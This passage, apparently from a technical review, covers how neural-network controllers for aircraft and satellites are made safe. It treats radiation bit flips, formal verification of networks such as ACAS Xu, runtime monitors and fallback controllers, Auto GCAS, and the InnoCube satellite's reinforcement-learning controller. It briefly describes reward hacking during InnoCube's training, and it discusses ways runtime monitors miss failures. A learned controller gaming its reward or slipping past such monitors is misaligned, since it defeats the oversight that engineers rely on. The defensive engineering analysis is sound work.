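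The comparison with error correction also depends on how many particles flip several bits at once. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third do, based on an earlier study's simulations of fairly modern chips. In Saab's 1996 flight experiment, the share was 2 percent. When Ma and Bloom assumed 10 percent instead, ordinary error correction did better at the 5 percent limit. The network results all come from simulated flips that accumulate until the computer reloads the weights. At the rate Ma and Bloom assume for low orbit, a satellite that reloaded its weights from a protected copy every day would have about one flipped bit in a million, far too few for even the unprotected networks to need repair.

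## Proving what a neural network will do before it is installed

Error-correcting memory can keep a network's weights from changing after training, but training may have produced the wrong weights. Engineers look for design faults in hand-written software with requirements tracing, code coverage and review. These methods reveal little about a trained network, so researchers have built tools that prove facts about its outputs.

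### Why coverage means little for a network

Requirements tracing fails for neural networks because training adjusts all the weights together, so engineers cannot trace any single weight to a requirement. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that partly makes up for this by searching a trained network for rules, such as neuron values that always lead to a particular output. But these rules describe what the network learned, which may differ from the requirements.

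Code coverage also fails because a network runs the same code for every input, so a single test can cover every statement. The only decisions come at the end of each neuron, where most of the networks described below apply ReLU, a rule that replaces negative values with zero.

Neuron coverage, proposed in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore, is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a set value. It is modeled on statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that tests run. High neuron coverage is too easy to achieve, since a few dozen ordinary images can activate nearly every neuron in a small network. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising it could make tests worse, with less natural inputs and fewer defects found. Stricter measures count combinations of active neurons, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too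 many to test. A neuron that no test activates shows that the tests have missed something, but activating it shows very little, because the output depends on how strongly all the neurons respond together.

### Bounding every output at once

Verification checks whether a neural network's output stays within a given safe set for every input in a given set, rather than testing one input at a time. A program called a verifier attempts this check. It proves that the property holds, finds a counterexample (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

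Most verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's values from limits on the layer before. Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first minus the second:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The two neurons always have the same value, so the true output, which is the difference between them, is always 0. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1. Simple interval bounds put each neuron's value between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. These limits are correct but far too wide, because the calculation allows one neuron to be at 0 while the other is at 1, although both receive the same x.

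Splitting the input range gives tighter limits. If x is between 0 and 0.5, both neurons lie in [0, 0.5], so their difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If x is between 0.5 and 1, both neurons lie in [0.5, 1] and the difference again lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so those limits hold for the whole range. With ten equal pieces, they shrink to [−0.1, 0.1]. In a method called branch and bound, a verifier splits only the pieces it has not yet proved safe. The number of pieces can still grow very fast. Cutting each of 5 inputs into ten parts makes 100,000 pieces, and doing the same to the 39 inputs of the InnoCube satellite's network would make 10³⁹.

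The best current verifiers bound each value with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves how the value depends on x. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is x − x = 0 and no splitting is needed. If x ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0 and no straight line fits it exactly. But in that range it lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the difference can't exceed (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 or, by the same reasoning, fall below −0.5.

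The verifier can then split on the neurons' behaviour. If x is negative, both neurons output 0. If x is positive, both output x. The difference is 0 in both cases, so two cases are enough to prove the exact answer. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron, but many neurons never switch within the chosen set of inputs and need no splitting.

### Compressing a collision-avoidance table

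The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It looks up its advice in a table calculated in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw calculation for this family of systems fills hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

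The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five options are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Researchers trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous options and nine values of the time, to imitate an early version of the table. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and scores every option, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together take up roughly 2.3 megabytes.

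A network that imitates a table makes some mistakes, and here a mistake could turn one aircraft towards another. In 2017 an early verifier called Reluplex was used to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" never has the best score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Some checks finished in seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

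Such proofs are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers solved them all, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, solved most in under five seconds and took 18 seconds on one of the hardest.

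The counterexamples vary in importance. Of the 47, 39 violate a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Violating it causes a needless turn rather than a collision. The property about an aircraft straight ahead holds for 42 of the 45 networks. The other three appear to be for encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or longer. "Clear of conflict" may be reasonable in those encounters, and if so, the error is in the property rather than the networks.

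Ten properties also cover only a small part of the table. Christensen and colleagues recommend a "Safety Net", in which a network handles most cases and a small table stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. They built this for two simplified systems. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 percent of the data, and for horizontal turns the whole system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. Correct answers are guaranteed only at the table's grid points. Real encounters nearly always fall between them, so the aircraft would have to round its measurements to a grid point first. An earlier version checked whole regions between grid points, but only for a single time value and fixed speeds.

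Another option is to do without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) turns the table into a chart of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. The chart gives exactly the same answers as the table, and a program can check properties on it directly. If it fits in the aircraft's memory, it seems a better choice than a network for a problem that starts out as a table. Most learned controllers don't start from a table, so neither approach helps them.

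### How large a network can be

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of its benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
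| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the verifier settled every VGG-16 case. Some of those cases let only a single pixel change, so few neurons could switch on or off. The transformer cases let every pixel change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Transformers also multiply intermediate values by each other, which straight lines approximate poorly. The results also depend on the time limit, which was 100 seconds for each transformer case. A manufacturer could let a verifier run for weeks.

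Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained this way. One labelled 84 percent of its test images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66 percent would keep the correct label if every pixel could change by up to 2/255. Another, which had to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57 percent correctly, and a verifier proved that 35 percent would keep the correct label. Across all six, 5 percent of 60,000 checks remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

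### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a program too, and may contain faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate did so most often, 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck made no such mistakes, although its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months.

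Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on the suggested input, but a false proof comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with the winner's 123. ACT may have a better method for this type of network. But the benchmark's creators had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the competition could easily have missed false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need an independent check.

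Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds each result, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail when the network runs. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error. To catch faults in the verifiers, the organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for ordinary software.

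### When each output changes the next input

The ten ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but an encounter involves a series. Each turn changes the angles and distance that the next network receives, and each piece of advice helps determine which network runs next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together by working backwards from unsafe states, and found that the compressed system was unsafe. In one encounter, the networks advised a weak right turn for nine seconds while the distance shrank from about 4,200 to 2,300 feet, and only then advised a strong one.

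Verifying such a closed loop is much harder than verifying the network alone, because the limits calculated for one step become the inputs to the next. Suppose a satellite's pointing error is between −1 and 1 degree, and each second its controller removes half of it. The true range halves every second. But simple interval arithmetic puts the error in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5], so the new error seems to lie in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten seconds the calculated limit is 58 degrees, while the true one is 0.001. Simplifying the subtraction before calculating the limits gives the right answer, because the new error is always half the old one. A real network and real equations of motion don't simplify so neatly, so some excess remains at each step and can grow.

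Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) wrote in October, in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, that formal verification works only for small state spaces and short time horizons, which makes it "impractical for complex spacecraft control". They also note that verifiers can often handle the networks themselves, because learned controllers usually have only two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 neurons.

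The strongest recent closed-loop result gives their claim partial support. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built a verifier called CLIPPER that treats the network and the equations of motion as one long calculation. It uses straight-line limits across many steps and splits the problem where this should tighten them most. They tried it on 12 standard problems, four of which had requirements that did not hold. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight:

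| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Navigation, harder version | 4 | 30 | 865 seconds | 265 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking in two dimensions | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not proved | not proved |

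So Hobbs and colleagues are too pessimistic about simple attitude control. Thirty steps would cover about half a minute of InnoCube's control loop, which is long enough for much of a turn. But InnoCube's network also depends on wheel speeds and the magnetic field, which a model with six variables would probably leave out. The docking problem supports their pessimism, since every tool failed on it even though it has only four variables. All of these proofs replace continuous motion with separate time steps, so they don't cover what happens between the steps.

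CLIPPER loses some precision because it describes the possible states at each step as an upright box. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 41 percent wider to contain it, and repeating this ten times makes the box 32 times as wide. This is probably why CORA, a verifier that uses more flexible shapes, was faster on the navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading changes.

Engineers can prove that a system will stay safe indefinitely by checking a single step instead of a long sequence. If every state in a safe region leads to another state in that region one step later, a system that starts there will never leave. Finding a suitable region can be difficult, however. Ladner and colleagues include 12 problems of this general kind, with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled them all, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. It also settled all 80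 checks of whether a learned quadrotor controller is stable, although those checks used a small network in place of the quadrotor's real motion. The restriction to short time horizons is therefore less of a barrier than Hobbs and colleagues suggest, but the restriction to small state spaces remains.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a network, like a proof about ordinary software, can't show that a requirement is wrong. For example, the ACAS Xu property that three networks violate may be too strict.

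A proof that assumes accurate measurements may show that a network always turns InnoCube towards its target, but it does not rule out the drift that a faulty gyroscope causes. Engineers could let the measured rotation rate in their model differ slightly from the true rate, and the verifier might then find the drift. But they would have to anticipate the fault, and each allowance of this kind widens the limits and makes a proof harder to find.

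It is hard to specify which camera images a proof should cover, because no one can write down which combinations of pixel values show a runway or a pedestrian. Most proofs about images therefore start from one photograph and show that small changes to its pixels won't change the label. The result applies only to that photograph and slight variations of it.

One benchmark in the competition involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. Its designers connected the controller to a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. With only four inputs to the combined network, several verifiers settled all 60 cases. The results apply to every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but they don't cover fog or a parked truck if the generator never produces them.

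The equations of motion can be wrong too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a controller trained in simulation may fail in reality because of forces missing from the model, sensor noise or limits on the motors. A proof that uses the same simplified model can miss the same problems. The proof also stops applying once the vehicle leaves the range of conditions it covers. If engineers have proved a controller safe for turning rates up to 1 degree per second and a stuck thruster spins the satellite at 2 degrees per second, the satellite needs to detect this and hand control to something else.

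## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks a controller while the vehicle is operating, so it can respond to conditions that proofs and tests did not cover. Usually, a neural network or other unproven controller proposes a command, and the monitor passes it on, alters it, or hands control to a simpler fallback controller that is easier to verify.

### The Simplex architecture

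The arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. They could try a new controller on a working plant because a trusted one would take over if the plant approached a dangerous state. Researchers later applied the design to neural networks.

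*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need not be as capable as the advanced controller. A network might point a satellite's camera quickly and with little energy, while the fallback only stops the satellite from turning. The 2026 spacecraft framework by Hobbs and colleagues distinguishes fallbacks that only prevent a particular violation from those that can also finish the mission, usually less well.

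The main attraction is that engineers can verify the monitor and fallback without analysing the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that this verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller.

### When to take over

Suppose a satellite carries a camera that must never point at the Sun. The satellite is turning towards the Sun at 2 degrees per second, and its wheels can slow it by 0.1 degrees per second every second. Stopping takes 20 seconds at an average of 1 degree per second, so the satellite turns another 20 degrees. If a second passes before the brakes act, it turns 2 degrees more. With ω for the turning rate, α for the braking and τ for the delay, the monitor must act at a distance of at least

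ω²/(2α) + ωτ = 2²/(2 × 0.1) + 2 × 1 = 22 degrees

At 1 degree per second, 6 degrees would be enough. At 2 degrees per second, the satellite can turn 2 degrees between checks if the monitor checks only once a second, so the monitor should act at 24 degrees instead of 22 unless the delay already includes the time between checks.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed from states that are safe, meaning that some available response can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Similarly, when the satellite is 10 degrees from the Sun and still turning toward it at 2 degrees per second, it has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid doing so.

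Most vehicles are too complicated for a formula this short. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the vehicle's current state in every cycle. The state counts as safe if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a condition it can hold, such as being parked for a car or flying in a level circle for an aircraft. The simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

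### Changing a command as little as possible

A monitor that switches controllers does not intervene until the last moment, and then it brakes fully. A filter intervenes earlier and more gently by replacing an unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive or zero when the vehicle is safe. For the satellite, let d be the angle to the Sun that will remain when the command takes effect. A suitable h is the angle left over after a full stop:

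h = d − ω²/(2α)

The filter accepts a command only if h does not shrink too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

If γ is 0.1 per second, h may shrink by at most 10 percent of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never fall below it.

Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the Sun, with negative values for braking. The angle d falls at the rate ω, and the stopping distance changes at the rate ωu/α, so dh/dt is −ω − ωu/α. Putting this into the condition gives

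u ≤ α(γh/ω − 1)

At 2 degrees per second, the limits are:

| Angle left, d | Spare angle, h | Largest permitted u (degrees per second²) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 40° | 0.10 | Any command |
| 40° | 20° | 0 | Coasting or braking |
| 30° | 10° | −0.05 | At least half braking |
| 20° | 0° | −0.10 | Full braking |

At 30 degrees, the filter passes a network command of −0.07 unchanged but replaces a command of 0.02 with −0.05. With several motors and limits, a small optimisation program can find the nearest permitted command in each cycle.

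The barrier must account for how hard the vehicle can brake. If engineers applied the same 10 percent rule to d alone, a satellite turning at 2 degrees per second with 20 degrees left would have to brake at 0.2 degrees per second², twice what its wheels can deliver.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of this theory on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their system flew on a modified F-16 in September 2024. In every cycle, it simulated a level 180-degree turn as the fallback and calculated how close that turn would come to a limit. It then blended the two commands:

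command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the safe region.

A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break through an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and the edge of a permitted area. The system kept the aircraft within these limits and completed all 14 planned tests. It limited g-forces more simply, by capping the command at 4 g, and the measured force exceeded the cap by fractions of a g. These tests are good evidence that the filter can work on a fast aircraft, but weaker evidence that it can work with a neural network, which may produce stranger commands than a test pilot would.

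### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The most convincing evidence from everyday use also comes from a system that supervises human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

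In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is the maker's own count, and it doesn't show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. But the 2016 case leaves little doubt that a simple fallback can prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities.

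Auto GCAS is spreading to other air forces and aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would install it on Super Hornet and Growler jets. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported in December 2026 that Israel would install it on its F-16s.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues explain why this order mattered. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them without its protection.

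To find out when an automatic pull-up would be needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a dive like the student's, at about 900 feet per second, that is roughly 1,350 feet. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

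### Is the network outside its operating domain?

Auto GCAS monitors the vehicle's state. Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, tests whether a network's input resembles its training data. It may raise an alarm before the vehicle is in danger. It can also help when a monitor cannot check the vehicle's state, for example when a network reads the aircraft's position from a camera image and no other sensor measures it.

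One method reuses the Kalman filter test, rᵀS⁻¹r. Here r is the difference between the current input and the average training input, and S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs.

The test can catch unusual combinations of readings, but it may miss an extreme value in a single one. The InnoCube satellite's network receives 39 readings, and an ordinary set of 39 scores about 39. If the readings are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the threshold for a one-in-a-million false alarm is about 97. A reading six standard deviations from its average adds 36 to the score and the other 38 add about 38, so the total is about 74 and raises no alarm. A test on that reading alone would have caught it, because the threshold for a single reading is 24. Engineers should therefore keep ordinary range checks as well.

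Distances between raw camera images mean little, because a small shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel. A monitor can instead compare values from the network's inner layers or use the network's confidence in its answer.

A neural network's confidence can be badly misleading on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a network gives an image the score 2x for "runway" and x for "road", where x is the strength of some feature. The usual formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability of "runway", 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If x is 1, that probability is 73 percent. If a strange image makes x equal to 10, far beyond anything in training, it rises to 99.995 percent. ReLU networks typically behave this way far from their training data because their scores change linearly there, so the gaps between them keep growing.

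A third method runs the network several times with different neurons switched off and measures how uncertain the combined answer is. Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose 20 such runs before a small satellite acts on a network's decision. Their monitor also checks physical limits, such as a battery charge above 20 percent. They have described the monitor only for a simulated satellite.

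Barma and colleagues expect the uncertainty check to detect weights that radiation has corrupted. It may detect some, but in the road-scene experiment by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, one flipped bit in the last layer could make a network give every pixel the same label. Switching off neurons in earlier layers would not remove that fault, so all 20 runs would probably give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

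Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss mistakes on familiar inputs. The violations verifiers found in the ACAS Xu networks all lay inside the input range those networks were built for. A gyroscope reading that is 0.1 degrees per second too high also looks ordinary. In their spacecraft framework, Hobbs and colleagues report that a watchdog's outlier score stayed low on a US satellite in 2026 while the satellite missed its pointing requirement as it turned away from the Sun.

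A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs also often raises false alarms, because many of those inputs are harmless. Its alarms are therefore better suited to triggering a mild response than an emergency stop. For example, slowing the satellite from 2 degrees per second to 1 would reduce its stopping distance from 22 degrees to 6.

### Safety nets

For a few problems, engineers can list every input on which a network is wrong. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues described Safety Nets, which depend on such a list to correct a collision-avoidance network. The system first checks a table of the network's mistakes and runs the network only if the table has no stored answer.

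| System | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks | Size of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 megabytes | 1.5 megabytes |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 megabytes | 221 megabytes |

The vertical system needs about 800,000 stored corrections, which take up 99 percent of its memory. More compact storage could shrink the whole system to about 20 megabytes.

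This works only if the correct answer is already known at every grid point and there are few enough points to check them all, which rules out camera images and most learned controllers. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 54,000 in their simplified one. The method guarantees only that the system matches the original table, including any mistakes in it.

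### Does the network's quality still matter?

Christensen and colleagues argue that even their worst network could be certified, because the table corrects all of the network's errors. This is right within the limits of the grid, and a worse network only makes the table larger. The same argument doesn't apply to most runtime monitors, because they don't have a list of correct answers.

Suppose a network proposes a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to handle one such command in 10,000. The vehicle then has an accident about once in a million hours. To meet the aviation target of one accident in a billion hours with the same monitor and fallback, the network could propose a dangerous command no more than once in 100,000 hours.

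A monitor still greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing that the network issues at most one dangerous command per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing with no dangerous commands, which a hundred vehicles running continuously could complete in four months. Showing that the monitor is reliable takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies. Without a monitor, showing the same level of safety would take three billion hours of testing the network. This calculation assumes that whatever causes the dangerous command doesn't also disable the monitor or the fallback.

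A monitor that shares a sensor with the network it checks can miss the same failures. For example, if a faulty gyroscope hides a drift from the network, a monitor that uses the same estimate will miss it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for using different algorithms or sensors, because copies of a learned component can share the same design faults.

A monitor that receives false data can cause an accident. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore made it check its supporting systems and stay inactive if one has failed. This prevents the monitor from causing such a crash, but leaves the pilot without its protection while it is inactive.

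The monitor's model of the vehicle can also be wrong. If a worn wheel can brake at only 0.08 degrees per second² instead of 0.1, the satellite needs 27 degrees to stop. A monitor that acts 22 degrees before the limit will let the camera swing 5 degrees past it. The F-16 similarly exceeded its g-limit because its controls responded in a more complicated way than Singletary and colleagues had assumed. Their model also left out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Engineers can add a safety margin, but then the monitor intervenes more often when nothing is wrong.

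Some situations, such as an orbit-insertion burn, have no safe fallback. A response that satisfies one limit may violate another. For example, turning a spacecraft's camera away from the Sun can point its solar panels or antenna the wrong way. In one failed simulation in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024), a satellite violated its limits on pointing, communication and battery charge together.

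Frequent switching can also do harm. If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the satellite is safe, and the network immediately resumes its turn towards the Sun, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds, which wears out the wheels and shakes the camera. Blending reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the F-16's pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by giving the fallback more control, but they wanted to leave the pilot some authority.

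A common remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the vehicle is well clear of danger. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. But with a bad network, the fallback may be in control most of the time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly protect the vehicle and don't check whether it can still complete its task. A delivery vehicle that brakes for every doubtful command could avoid collisions but run out of charge before it arrives.

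## Neural networks that have steered satellites in orbit

Very few learned controllers have flown in space. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers, only three of which report tests in orbit. Those three describe two flights, one on the InnoCube satellite and one with a robot inside the International Space Station. The count leaves out a third flight, by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An earlier attempt on OPS-SAT, a European test satellite, checked the software's connections to the spacecraft in orbit but never ran the learned algorithm there.

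### Learning by trial and error

All three networks were trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the network receives measurements and chooses an action, and a simulator calculates what the vehicle does next. A formula called the reward scores the result. The training program then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Engineers don't have to work out the right action in advance, but they do have to write a reward that describes good behaviour.

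Djebko and colleagues scored InnoCube's network once per simulated second. In their first version of the scoring, a satellite 20 degrees off target and getting closer earned about 0.9 points, before deductions for turning fast. If it was moving away and speeding up, it lost about 1.1 points. If it had overshot but was slowing down, it lost slightly less. Within about 1 degree of the target, it could earn up to 11 points a second by holding still.

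The best action now may pay off only later, so the training maximises a sum of present and future rewards. For InnoCube's wheels, each second's reward counted 5 percent less than that of the second before:

total = r₀ + 0.95 · r₁ + 0.95² · r₂ + …

Eleven points a minute from now are therefore worth only about half a point today, which gives the network a reason to hurry.

A network may also score well in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. When InnoCube's operators limited how fast the satellite could turn, the team added a penalty for exceeding 10 degrees per second. To stop the network from responding by jerking the wheels back and forth, they also penalized abrupt changes in its commands. The network then trained with both penalties for a billion simulated seconds, or about 32 years.

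The network was trained on the ground, and its weights stay fixed in orbit, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes there. It is small, with about 11,000 weights, and the satellite's 40-megahertz processor calculates each set of torques in only 38 milliseconds.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Reinforcement learning takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the simulator has to be fast, and a fast simulator leaves out detail. A network can come to depend on something that is true only in the simulator, such as a wheel that always responds at once. Engineers call the resulting difference in performance the simulation-to-reality gap. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who build robots on Earth can often close this gap by repeatedly testing the robot, improving the simulator and retraining, but satellite operators get far fewer attempts.

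The InnoCube team tried to reduce the gap between the simulator and the real satellite by measuring the hardware. They cooled a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and recorded the errors of its gyroscopes and magnetometers as it warmed up. They then made these errors 20 percent larger in the simulator.

They also varied the simulated satellite from run to run, a method called domain randomisation. They changed its resistance to turning, its orbit, its sensor errors and, in the final training, its initial rate of rotation. A network that has learned to control many slightly different satellites is more likely to cope with the real one, as long as the real one lies within the range of variation.

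After launch, the InnoCube satellite turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field exerted an unwanted torque on it. The team planned to cancel this torque with two sets of electromagnets, and trained the final network with cancellation errors of up to 25 percent. They later decided that running both sets together was too risky. One set could cancel only about 76 percent of the torque on the worst axis, which left an error of about 24 percent, just within the range used in training.

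The real reaction wheels had three faults that the simulator did not include:

- After being switched on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond, and the delay was random.
- Near zero speed, a wheel could ignore commands for several seconds and then suddenly jump.
- The measured speed could change by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the real speed had not.

The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to see how well it adapted. On 8 December 2025, one wheel twice stopped responding near zero speed, but the manoeuvre still succeeded in 132 seconds. On 13 December, the three wheels started one after another, and the satellite still settled on its target in 58 seconds.

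This is good evidence that the network could tolerate the wheel faults, but weaker evidence that domain randomisation was the reason. Any controller that measures and corrects its error every second will recover from many brief disturbances, whether it was trained or designed by an engineer. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to fly a second network trained without the variations.

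### The Safety Cage and the first flight

The network ran inside what the team called a Safety Cage, which has two parts. The first caps the torque and speed of the wheels, regardless of the network's output. The second, a runtime monitor, switches off the controller and leaves the satellite idle if it turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis.

Faster rotation could bend the satellite's four flexible antennas and interrupt radio contact. Idling is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. The designers also considered that a corrupted network file could crash the attitude software. The satellite never loads an uploaded network automatically, so restarting the software clears a bad one.

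The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was passing over its ground station. The network turned the satellite about 149 degrees, brought it within 1 degree of the target after 114 seconds, and held it there for more than four and a half minutes, until the recorded test period ended. This was an earlier network, trained without the caps on the wheels or the limit on the satellite's rotation.

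The caps on wheel speed made the test safer than the 20-degree limit alone would have. Two of the wheels could spin at no more than 1,000 revolutions per minute, and the third at no more than 500. Based on the parts' published masses and dimensions, which determine their resistance to turning, a satellite starting at rest could reach about 8 degrees per second around two axes and 17 around the third. Even a network that commanded full torque in one direction would therefore not have triggered the monitor.

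By December the team had raised the caps to 1,500 and 700 revolutions per minute. The same calculation gives 12 degrees per second about two axes and 24 about the third. The monitor could therefore have mattered, but mainly for rotation about the satellite's long axis.

### Thirteen manoeuvres in December

The retrained network flew two series of manoeuvres in December, and InnoCube's existing controller flew the same two series for comparison. Both series began with a manoeuvre from wherever the satellite was pointing. The first continued with six identical turns of 120 degrees, and the second with five different turns of 120 to 180 degrees, one of which was the same turn as in the first series. The team counted a manoeuvre as successful if the error on all three axes stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

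| Series | Network settled | Time taken | Existing controller settled | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven repeated manoeuvres | 7 of 7 | 44 to 96 seconds | 3 of 7 | 66 to 74 seconds |
| Six varied manoeuvres | 6 of 6 | 52 to 124 seconds | 2 of 6 | 78 and 134 seconds |

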